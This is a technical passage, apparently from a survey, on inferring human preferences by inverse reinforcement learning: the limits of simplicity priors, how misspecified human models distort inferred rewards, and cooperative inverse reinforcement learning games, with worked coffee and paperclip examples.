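Propositions 7 and 8 show that a preference for simplicity can count only slightly against the bad explanations. To show that it would favour them, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that any decomposition people would endorse is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They offer this as Conjecture 9 and support it with informal arguments. They say that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

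One argument is that human error is complicated. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An acceptable planner has to include this bias, how strong it is in each person, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would let someone compute how much the person loses in every state. That calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the person loses nothing under the first two and exactly 1 at every step under the negated one.

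They also argue that people's judgements about rationality contain information that behaviour does not. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. People disagree about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the standard rules of rational choice, and some participants changed their minds about it after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple method of inferring what a person wanted from their behaviour, but nobody has found one.

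These arguments show that the true explanation is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. Suppose people act as they do because they have wants and a flawed way of pursuing them. The shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might then simulate both. Every degenerate pair would have to contain this program plus a wrapper, so the true explanation would be slightly shorter than all of them. Propositions 7 and 8 don't rule this out. The failed search for a recipe is also weak evidence, since physicists haven't finished their search either and few people take that as a reason to stop preferring simple laws.

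In a talk about the paper, Armstrong offers what amounts to an answer. He imagines an observer who has a complete diagram of how an agent's knowledge and preferences combine to produce an action, but with the labels erased. The observer could swap "knowledge" and "preferences" and the diagram would still fit. So even if the shortest program contains the person's wants, it need not mark which part they are. Marking them takes extra bits, though perhaps not many, since ten bits are enough to pick one division out of a thousand. Armstrong concedes that knowing the diagram rules out a huge number of possibilities, but he thinks far too many remain.

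Conjecture 9 is plausible, but the case for it is not strong. The argument against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the negated pair remains even if the true explanation is the shortest.

Another objection is that the same reasoning would count against Occam's razor in physics, where it seems to serve physicists well when they choose between theories that fit all the data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses this comparison using a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, so a physicist who chose the angels would still make all the right predictions. A robot that chose the wrong human preferences would also make all the right predictions, but it would do the wrong thing when it acted on those preferences. A commenter on the essay gives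 the examples of a robot that decides people don't really want their morning coffee, and another that decides people do want heroin and are mistaken to abstain, because they would want it once they had tried it.

As well as making predictions, physicists want to separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions, so that they can work out what would have happened under different conditions. They can set up new starting conditions and watch the same laws act on them, but nobody can replace a person's wants, or at least the ones that matter most to that person, and watch the same planner pursue the new ones.

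### What a designer has to add

Since simplicity is not enough, the robot needs some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann propose.

The obvious candidate is that people are *nearly rational*. Kang states what this achieves when the robot knows the planner exactly and the planner is noisily rational. The robot can still add a term built from any function $\Phi$ of the state without changing the predicted behaviour:

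$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\Phi(s')\right].$$

This raises the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The assumption helps a great deal, because without it the robot could not rule out any reward function. In the drinks example, where today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow, the robot infers the exact difference in reward between coffee and tea.

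But "nearly" needs a definite meaning. If the robot assumes that people are fully rational, it will treat every mistake as intended, and conclude that someone who gets drunk and knocks over a friend's dresser planned to do it. A preference for simplicity makes this worse because, according to Armstrong, full rationality is among the simplest explanations of human behaviour, alongside full anti-rationality and having no preferences at all.

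*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether the robot could learn the errors from data. It replaced the assumed planner with a differentiable one, which a program can adjust step by step to match how demonstrators plan. Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong one. However, the differentiable planner was only an approximation, and switching to it from an exact planner worsened the inferences far more than learning improved them. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

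*A limit on how badly people do* is a weaker assumption, because it does not say what form their errors take. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared number $\epsilon_k$, the most that they lose under the true reward function. The learner keeps every reward function that respects all the declared limits:

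$$\{R : \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_k,R)\le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every demonstrator } k\},$$

with regret measured per step and the scale of the rewards fixed in advance. Suppose someone makes coffee on 95% of mornings, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. They lose 0.05 a morning if they want coffee and 0.95 if they want tea. A declared limit of 0.1 excludes tea at once, whereas a limit of 1 excludes nothing.

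This lets the learner combine demonstrations from people who are each bad at most of a task. Kim and colleagues simulated a grid with 20 portals and demonstrators who each knew how to use only one. They measured how much the truly best policy seems to lose when judged by the inferred reward function. This loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method based on noisy rationality barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the average of the poor demonstrations. They found a similar advantage when training a small language model on arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who each knew one of five tools.

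Some degenerate explanations remain, because a reward function that scores everything equally still respects every limit. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse, so the designer must also know such a policy. They acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the learner's performance. That check requires some other evidence of what the person wanted. If a limit is too tight, the learner may discard the true reward function.

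*People's judgements of one another* are another possible source. People routinely judge that someone else has made a mistake, and they often agree with each other. This agreement is in some tension with the case for Conjecture 9, which relies on people disagreeing about what is rational. Probably people agree about some cases, such as the spelling bee contestant's mistake, and disagree about others, such as the Allais paradox. A robot that used these judgements would do well where people agree, but where they disagree it would adopt the opinions of whoever it asked. Asking people about themselves doesn't avoid this problem, because their answers change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

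Programmers already add such judgements without noticing. In Armstrong's example, a clickbait filter removes an article it should have kept, and the programmer fixes the "bug", putting their own values into the system. This works tolerably because people's values are so similar. Armstrong hopes that a small set of starting assumptions would let a machine use the huge psychological literature on which behaviours are biases, and guesses that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest.

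*Tasks whose reward is already known* come closest to the experiment that physicists can do but researchers who study preferences mostly can't. If a researcher sets the goal, the demonstrator's behaviour shows how they pursue it, and if the researcher varies the goal, the same planner has to work with different reward functions. Supervised Reward Inference, the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, gets its information this way, from training tasks that each include some behaviour and a set of situations labelled with their true rewards.

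With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predictions converge to the average reward function given the behaviour. This average is the right reward function to optimise when the robot has no more to learn. The proof requires the labelled situations to cover everywhere the robot might go.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled situations each. In one test, the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrators only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the approach also worked when demonstrators always reached for the wrong place.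 In some cases this was the mirror image of the right place, which is roughly equivalent to a negated planner for a robot arm. Consistent errors did less harm than random ones because the learner can correct for errors it can predict.

The method also did well on the grid-world benchmark from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. It recovered nearly all the available reward from every type of biased demonstrator, and it matched or beat the learned planner in every condition. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that it benefits from inferring reward directly from behaviour instead of learning a planner and then inverting it.

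This approach needs a lot of data. On a pick-and-place test with erratic demonstrators, the robot closed 78% of the distance when the learner had all the training data, but 2% when the learner had only 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each. Where the labels missed parts of the space, the learner sometimes inferred false peaks in the reward, and the robot went to those instead of the goal.

All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated, so the true rewards were known and the demonstrators' habits stayed the same from training to testing. A researcher can set people's goals for a laboratory task but not in everyday life. The method therefore has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, and laboratory data cannot show whether they do.

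## How much harm does a slightly wrong human model do?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people choose, but researchers can hope for a nearly correct one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a slight error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. If the reward error stays in proportion to the model error, better psychology will steadily produce better robots, but otherwise a robot may go badly wrong however much the psychology improves.

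### A small quirk in the wrong place

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a robot that knows the form of the reward function but not the value of its parameters $\theta$. For example, a machine might have a dial that sets the share of coffee in a milky drink, from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ might be the share the person likes best. The robot assumes a human model $\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$, but the person actually follows $\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ is the true value of $\theta$. The robot infers $\tilde\theta$, the value that makes the observed actions most probable under its model.

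They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)=\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the person more often does things that the model gave a low probability. If the model predicts coffee on 73% of mornings and the person takes it on 80%, the divergence is about 0.013.

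Their first theorem is bad news. Take any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of observations and any $\varepsilon>0$. Then some human policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the model in every state and for every $\theta$, and yet

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2>\tfrac12\,\sup_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2 .$$

The proof builds an awkward person. They act exactly as the model predicts, except that when their true parameter is $\theta^*$ they have a strong liking for tiny slivers of the action range around the very actions the robot happened to see. The slivers can be so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence, but they contain all of the robot's data. The construction works for any $\theta^*$, so Hong and colleagues pick one far from $\tilde\theta$. (The factor of a half is too generous. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot infers 0.5, the truth is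 at most 0.5 away, which gives a quarter of the largest squared distance. The construction does guarantee a quarter, which is bad enough.)

In their own example, restated for the dial, a person wants almost pure milk but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to stop the dial in one sliver at the all-coffee end. A robot that sees a single cup from that sliver concludes that the person likes black coffee. But if the sliver is a trillionth of the dial wide, the person stops there less than once in a thousand cups. Hong and colleagues tried to exclude such bad luck by requiring every observed action to be the person's most likely one. That requirement is weak on a continuous dial, because the person may almost never use even the most likely single setting. The researchers concede this but don't expect the case to arise in practice.

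### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem assumes that both policies are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. This means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against $\theta$, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c>0$:

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\,\log\pi(a\mid s;\theta)\le -c$$

With several parameters, the curve must bend at least this much in every direction.

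Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right],$$

where the average on the right weights each state by how often the person visits it and compares the policies only at the true $\theta^*$. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. With unlimited data, the inferred $\tilde\theta$ maximizes $\ell$. The constant $c$ sets a minimum rate at which $\ell$ falls away from this maximum, so $\ell(\tilde\theta)-\ell(\theta^*)\ge\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. No model can give the person's actions a higher average log-probability than their own policy does, so $\ell(\tilde\theta)-\ell(\theta^*)$ is at most the average divergence. Combining the two inequalities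 gives the theorem.

Suppose coffee is worth $\theta$ and tea 0, with $\theta$ between −2 and 2, and the robot assumes noisy rationality with $\beta=1$, so $c$ is about 0.105. Under this model, a person for whom coffee is worth 1 would take it on 73% of mornings, but the actual person is a little more consistent and takes it on 80%. The robot therefore infers a value of 1.39, and the squared error is 0.15, within the theorem's limit of 0.24. If the robot allows values between −5 and 5, $c$ falls below 0.007 and the limit rises above 3.8. The limit rises because people with very strong preferences nearly always choose the same thing, so the robot can learn little from their behaviour about how strong those preferences are.

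Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never turn them towards vanilla. They show that this condition can fail with a simple example on a three-by-three grid. Going up from the centre is worth $\theta$ or $10-\theta$, whichever is larger, and it is the best move only when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6. If a robot saw someone go up, the likelihood of $\theta$ would therefore have two peaks, at opposite ends of the range.

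They also work out what the theorem implies for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the robot assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The limit is proportional to the error, which is encouraging, but the constant is enormous. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit comes to 500. A divergence of 500 would rule out practically nothing.

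So the experiments matter more than this formula. Hong and colleagues used three 8-by-4 grids, each with lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Every move had a 30% chance of going astray. The robot watched simulated people who underestimated that chance or were short-sighted, and had to infer the goal's value from 64 options between 1 and 4. In all three grids, a small divergence came with a small reward error, and the reward error grew more slowly than the divergence.

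Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot learned from 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game. The researchers then recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate them. The error in the inferred position shrank as the robot's model moved step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation.

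This is good evidence that the adversarial case is rare, though the test was easier for the robot than most real problems would be. The robot had to find only one number, and the "real" human policy was a single imitation of ten people pooled together. The robot's model also approached that policy in a straight line, whereas psychologists improving a model of people may correct one bias and leave another in place.

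### A small reward error can be an expensive one

Both theorems concern the distance between reward parameters, not regret, and the size of that distance doesn't determine how much regret results. The robot that valued coffee at 1.39 instead of 1 would still make coffee, so its error causes no regret. In Lunar Lander, an error of 0.05 in the pad's position is a squared error of only 0.0025, but if the pad is narrow, a craft that aims for the wrong spot misses it.

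Hong and colleagues chose this measure because some new environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one. They argue that nobody can bound the robot's performance in a new environment without knowing what that environment is.

If the learned reward is within $\delta$ of the true one for every action in every state, a robot that optimises it has a regret of at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in any environment. For $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 0.2, or a fifth of a cup of coffee, when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, but 20 cups when it is 0.999. A small error in $\theta$ can still produce a large $\delta$ if the reward changes steeply with $\theta$, as it does at the edge of the landing pad.

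Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to squared distance because a change of units can put two equivalent reward functions far apart. Conversely, a reward function that gives 0.01 for coffee and −0.01 for tea is very close to one that gives the reverse, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the parts of a reward function that cannot affect how policies rank, rescale the rest to a standard size, and then measure the distance. On their scale, 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and 0.5 means the two reward functions are roughly unrelated. This distance does bound regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, provided that the environment stays the same.

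### Which errors the standard models tolerate

An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), examines the stricter question of which errors in the human model do no harm at all. It assumes unlimited data and requires the inferred reward function to match the true one exactly, either in its best policies or in its ranking of all policies.

| Model the robot assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
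|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the best actions are always the person's most frequent ones | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The middle row is the most useful. A robot that assumes noisy rationality will find the best policy even if the person's errors follow a quite different pattern, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and, in every state, takes a best action more often than any other action. A person who usually gives in to the doughnut shop doesn't meet the second condition, because the action they take most often is the mistake.

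None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that a slightly wrong discount factor need not give a similar ranking of policies, as they had presumed in 2022 that it would. For all three models, however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which is about as far as a randomly chosen reward function would be.

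In their example, a person can go straight from A to C or stop at B on the way. If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9, adding 900 to the reward for going from A to B and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for going from B to C leaves the detour's value unchanged, since $900-0.9\times1000=0$. The robot therefore can't distinguish the altered reward function from the original. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.89, the changes raise the detour's value by $900-0.89\times1000=10$, which could easily reverse the best choice. Larger changes would have the same effect at a discount factor of 0.8999.

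The corresponding theorem for the effects of actions relies on the same ambiguity as the example of the coffee machine that burns some of its cups. Suppose a step to the right on a slippery floor lands a person right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for landing straight right and 2 for each diagonal. But on a dry floor, where the person always lands straight right, the step earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. A robot that is wrong about how slippery the floor is can therefore mistake one reward function for the other.

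Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous human model, including noisy rationality, is safe against small errors in the observed policy. If coffee is worth 1.01 and tea 0.99, a noisily rational person with $\beta=1$ chooses coffee on 50.5% of mornings. If the values were swapped, they would choose it on 49.5%. An error of one percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking.

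Near-even choices don't show that little is at stake. At $\beta=1$, someone this close to indifferent loses only 0.02 a morning from the wrong drink. But the same percentages also fit a very erratic person with $\beta=0.01$, for whom the right drink is worth 2 more than the wrong one.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments of Hong and colleagues, who varied the discount factor and found nothing alarming. The results differ mostly because of which reward functions the robot could infer. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including the one with 900 and −1,000 in it, and a single bad pair is enough to break a guarantee. In Hong and colleagues' gridworld, the robot could infer only how much the goal was worth. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the candidates may avoid their negative results, but point out that the true reward function must still be among them, which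 is hard to ensure. They also fairly criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and for leaving it unclear when strong log-concavity holds. It seems reasonable to expect proportional errors when the reward function has a few well-chosen parameters, but much less safe when it could take almost any shape.

### When the wrong model hurts more than the bias

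A human model can also assume the wrong kind of decision-making. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control, each by changing a term in the equation that defines optimal planning. The main test used 20 random environments with ten states each, 64 candidate reward functions and up to 30 observed steps. The robot updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, so any failure came from the behaviour or the human model, not from a poor inference algorithm.

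The robot's score was its *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability it ended up giving to the true reward function. This loss is high when the robot is confident and wrong. A robot with even odds on coffee and tea has a loss of 0.69, while one that is 99.3% confident in the wrong drink has a loss of 5.

A robot that wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The robot assumes the person saw both rewards and concludes that the nearby one must be nearly as good.

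The biases themselves did much less damage. When the robot had the correct model, every bias except loss aversion made people more informative than perfectly rational people at some strength of the bias. Chan and colleagues show why in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward function, so the robot's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 of a uniform guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preferences and reduced the loss to 0.690.

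A robot does not need an exact model of the human to benefit. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was enough, and a robot that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This suggests that designers should first identify the main biases in a task and measure them precisely later. However, all the people were simulated, and real people have several biases at once.

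### Options the person never considered

Even a robot with the right account of someone's biases can still misjudge their situation, such as whether they were trying to teach it or which options they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye. They never noticed the cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes they compared the two will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

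Freedman and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter by simulating people who demonstrated routes across four grids with patches of lava. They varied the routes the person could choose from and the routes the robot believed were available, with 24 runs for each type of mismatch. They measured regret against a robot that knows the person's real options, so regret can be negative if a mistaken belief happens to help.

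The median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, because the robot usually ended up with the same policy. But the average regret was 0.23 when the robot imagined extra routes, including the best one, and overlooked none of the person's real options. When it also overlooked some of the real options, the average rose to 2.06 and the worst case to 24.7.

In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose a person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route and believes that the person turned down several shorter routes with less lava, so it concludes that they want to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible. The robot is wrong about which options the person had, even though its model of how people choose between options is correct.

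Some mismatches cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from list X as from list Y, and the robot is as likely to mistake X for Y as Y for X, the expected regret is exactly zero, because swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain. In the experiments, when both lists included the best route, assuming the person had too few options led to an average loss of 0.04, and assuming too many led to an average gain of 0.04. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list. That advice is sound if people notice their best option, but the peanut buyer did not notice theirs.

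### A mistaken expert in a new environment

Villin and colleagues, whose learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates, also give guarantees for an expert who is slightly mistaken. Unlike the bounds of Hong and colleagues, theirs concern regret, and they cover environments that the learner has not seen. (Their measure of value includes a bonus for acting randomly, which is how they represent a noisy expert.)

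They assume that the expert behaves as though pursuing a slightly wrong reward function, the same one in every training environment. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ be the most that the expert loses in any training environment as a result. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the learner's regret in a training environment is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}},$$

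where $d_\star$ and $d_U$ reflect how much there is to learn about the reward. The fraction shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ stays, and no number of demonstrations removes it. In an unfamiliar environment there is a further term for aspects of the reward that none of the training environments could reveal.

The assumption also covers cases where the learner overestimates or underestimates how erratic the expert is, since this error has the same effect as rescaling the reward. The limit on the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts it to a quarter.

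This guarantee is desirable because it keeps the error in proportion to the expert's own, but it covers only a narrow range of mistakes. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the wrong weights must be very close to the right ones. For a ten-step task, with the features and the noise parameter scaled to 1, the theorem allows a distance of at most 1/110. The experiments all used an expert who was optimal up to noise, so they did not test the method on larger mistakes. The requirement that one wrong reward function explain the expert everywhere is even stricter. A short-sighted person may ignore a distant reward in one maze but walk straight to it in another where it is close by, and a single reward function may not be able to explain both choices.

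## How does a cooperative game change what the robot does?

So far, the robot has watched a person who behaves as if it weren't there, inferred what they want, and acted on that inference. But a person who knows the robot is learning from them can help it, and the robot can ask questions if the person is available.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) to cover both possibilities. They find two flaws in the simple plan of learning the person's reward function by IRL and then pursuing it. One is that the robot would end up trying to get coffee for itself, which a fixed objective of serving the human prevents. The other is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, but making coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot is a poor way to teach it. The person would do better to explain the steps, show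 the robot where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heating plate too long. Standard IRL doesn't allow for this kind of teaching, or for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does or try making a cup, "even if the first results are undrinkable".

### The pieces of the game

A CIRL game, also called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by the tuple

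$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\ \{\mathcal A_H,\mathcal A_R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta,R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma\rangle,$$

where the subscripts $H$ and $R$ stand for the human and the robot. For the kitchen, suppose that the person can put out a red mug or a blue one, and that the robot makes the drink.

| Item | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal S$ | The states of the world, which both players see | What is on the shelf |
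| $\mathcal A_H$ | The human's actions | Put out a mug, answer a question |
| $\mathcal A_R$ | The robot's actions | Make coffee, make tea, ask |
| $T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)$ | The probability of the next state, given what both players did | Both jars are full again the next morning |
| $\Theta$ | The possible values of the reward parameter $\theta$ | Wants coffee, wants tea |
| $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$ | The reward, which is the same for both players | 1 for the right drink, 0 otherwise |
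| $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ | The probability of each first state and each $\theta$, which both players know | Jars full, even odds on coffee and tea |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

Play begins with a random draw of the first state and $\theta$ from $P_0$. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions at the same moment, and then see what the other did. Both receive the reward, and $T$ determines the next state. The parameter $\theta$ stays the same throughout. (In some versions the human moves first at each step, so the robot can respond at once.)

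The robot earns the reward but can't observe it. Its policy may depend only on the states and actions so far, because it could work out $\theta$ if it saw the reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let their assistant see the reward after every round.

### Why asking and teaching pay

Nobody has to program the robot to be curious. Suppose it gives even odds to coffee and tea, and the person drops no hints. If it serves coffee every morning from now on, it has an expected value of 5, because the drink is right with probability one half and a lifetime of right drinks is worth 10. If it spends the first morning asking, nobody gets a drink that day, but every later drink is right, which is worth $0.9\times 10=9$. A robot that simply maximises the shared reward will therefore ask. Had it already seen the person choose five coffees and reached a belief of 0.993, serving coffee at once would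 be worth 9.93, and it would not bother them. The break-even belief is 0.9. (Much the same arithmetic can give an uncertain robot a reason to let a person switch it off.)

The human has a matching reason to teach. Anything the robot does well later counts towards the human's own reward, so the human can gain overall by giving up a little reward now to make the robot better informed. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) describes both incentives as indirect, and contrasts them with games that directly reward the two players for the accuracy of the robot's inference. Under CIRL, information has value only if it changes what the robot does. For example, a person has no reason to teach the robot whether they like cocoa if cocoa will never be on the shelf.

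This incentive exists only because the human is a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier model of assistance by Alan Fern and colleagues, in which the robot also helps a person towards a hidden goal but the person is part of the environment. The robot in that model can still learn from the person, but the person can't respond to the fact that it is learning.

In what economists call the principal–agent problem, an employer must design wages so that employees with their own goals will serve the firm. The robot in a CIRL game has no goals separate from the human's, so its behaviour can depart from the human's interest only because it lacks information.

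### Reducing two players to one

An optimal pair of policies earns the most reward that a human and a robot could earn together if they agreed on everything before the human learned $\theta$. Such a pair looks hard to find because, when several players each have private information, each may have to track what the others believe, including their beliefs about its own beliefs. Known algorithms for the general problem take time that grows doubly exponentially with its size.

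CIRL is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information. We can imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see but doesn't know $\theta$. Before each step, she gives the robot an action and the human a *decision rule*, which assigns an action to each possible $\theta$. One such rule is "red mug if you want coffee, blue mug if you want tea". The human applies the rule to their own $\theta$, and the coordinator sees which mug they choose.

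The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state and acts on a belief about the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the game (Theorem 1). The coordinator can issue instructions that reproduce any pair of policies the two players might follow. The players also don't need an actual coordinator, because each has seen everything she has and can work out what she would say. Each hidden state in her problem is a pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are only $|\mathcal S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, however long the game has lasted.

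The reduction also limits what the robot has to remember. In any POMDP, some optimal policy depends on the past only through the current belief. The coordinator and the robot have the same information, so the robot needs only the current state and its belief $b$ about $\theta$. If two histories of mugs and questions leave it with the same belief, it can treat them alike. The human needs to know the state, their own $\theta$, and the robot's belief, because how much there is to teach depends on what the robot already believes.

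After seeing an action $a_H$, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta)\ \propto\ b(\theta)\;\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b;\theta).$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that this update depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action the robot saw. For example, the robot can't infer anything from a red mug until it knows when the person would have put out the blue one.

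The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator must choose among $|\mathcal A_H|^{|\Theta|}\,|\mathcal A_R|$ possible instructions at each step, a number that grows exponentially with the number of possible wishes. With two mugs, two drinks and two possible wishes, and leaving questions aside, there are $2^2\times 2=8$ instructions. With ten possible wishes there are 2,048, and with thirty there are over two billion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later found a way to avoid this growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

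### Paperclips and staples

In *apprenticeship learning*, a person demonstrates a task and the robot later does it alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a CIRL game with two phases. The person and the robot take turns in the learning phase, and only the robot acts in the deployment phase. Their smallest example has one action in each phase.

The person makes two items of office stationery: two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, so $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth

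$$\theta p+(1-\theta)q.$$

The robot begins with the belief that $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

An expert here is a person who maximises the value of their own two items and ignores what the robot learns from them. They make two staples if $\theta<0.5$ and two paperclips if $\theta>0.5$. They are willing to make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Now let $\theta=0.49$. The expert makes two staples, and the robot infers that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples would be worth 67.5, 50 of each would be worth 50, and 90 paperclips would be worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. But the expert likes paperclips almost as much as staples. To them, 90 staples are worth $90\times 0.51=45.9$, while 50 of each would have been worth 50.

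| The person makes | Worth to them | The robot's mean for $\theta$ | The robot makes | Worth to them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

Making one of each lowers the person's reward from their own items by 0.02 but raises their reward from the robot's items by 4.1. The expert demonstration is worse than none, because a robot that had seen nothing would have kept its initial mean of 0.5 and made 50 of each.

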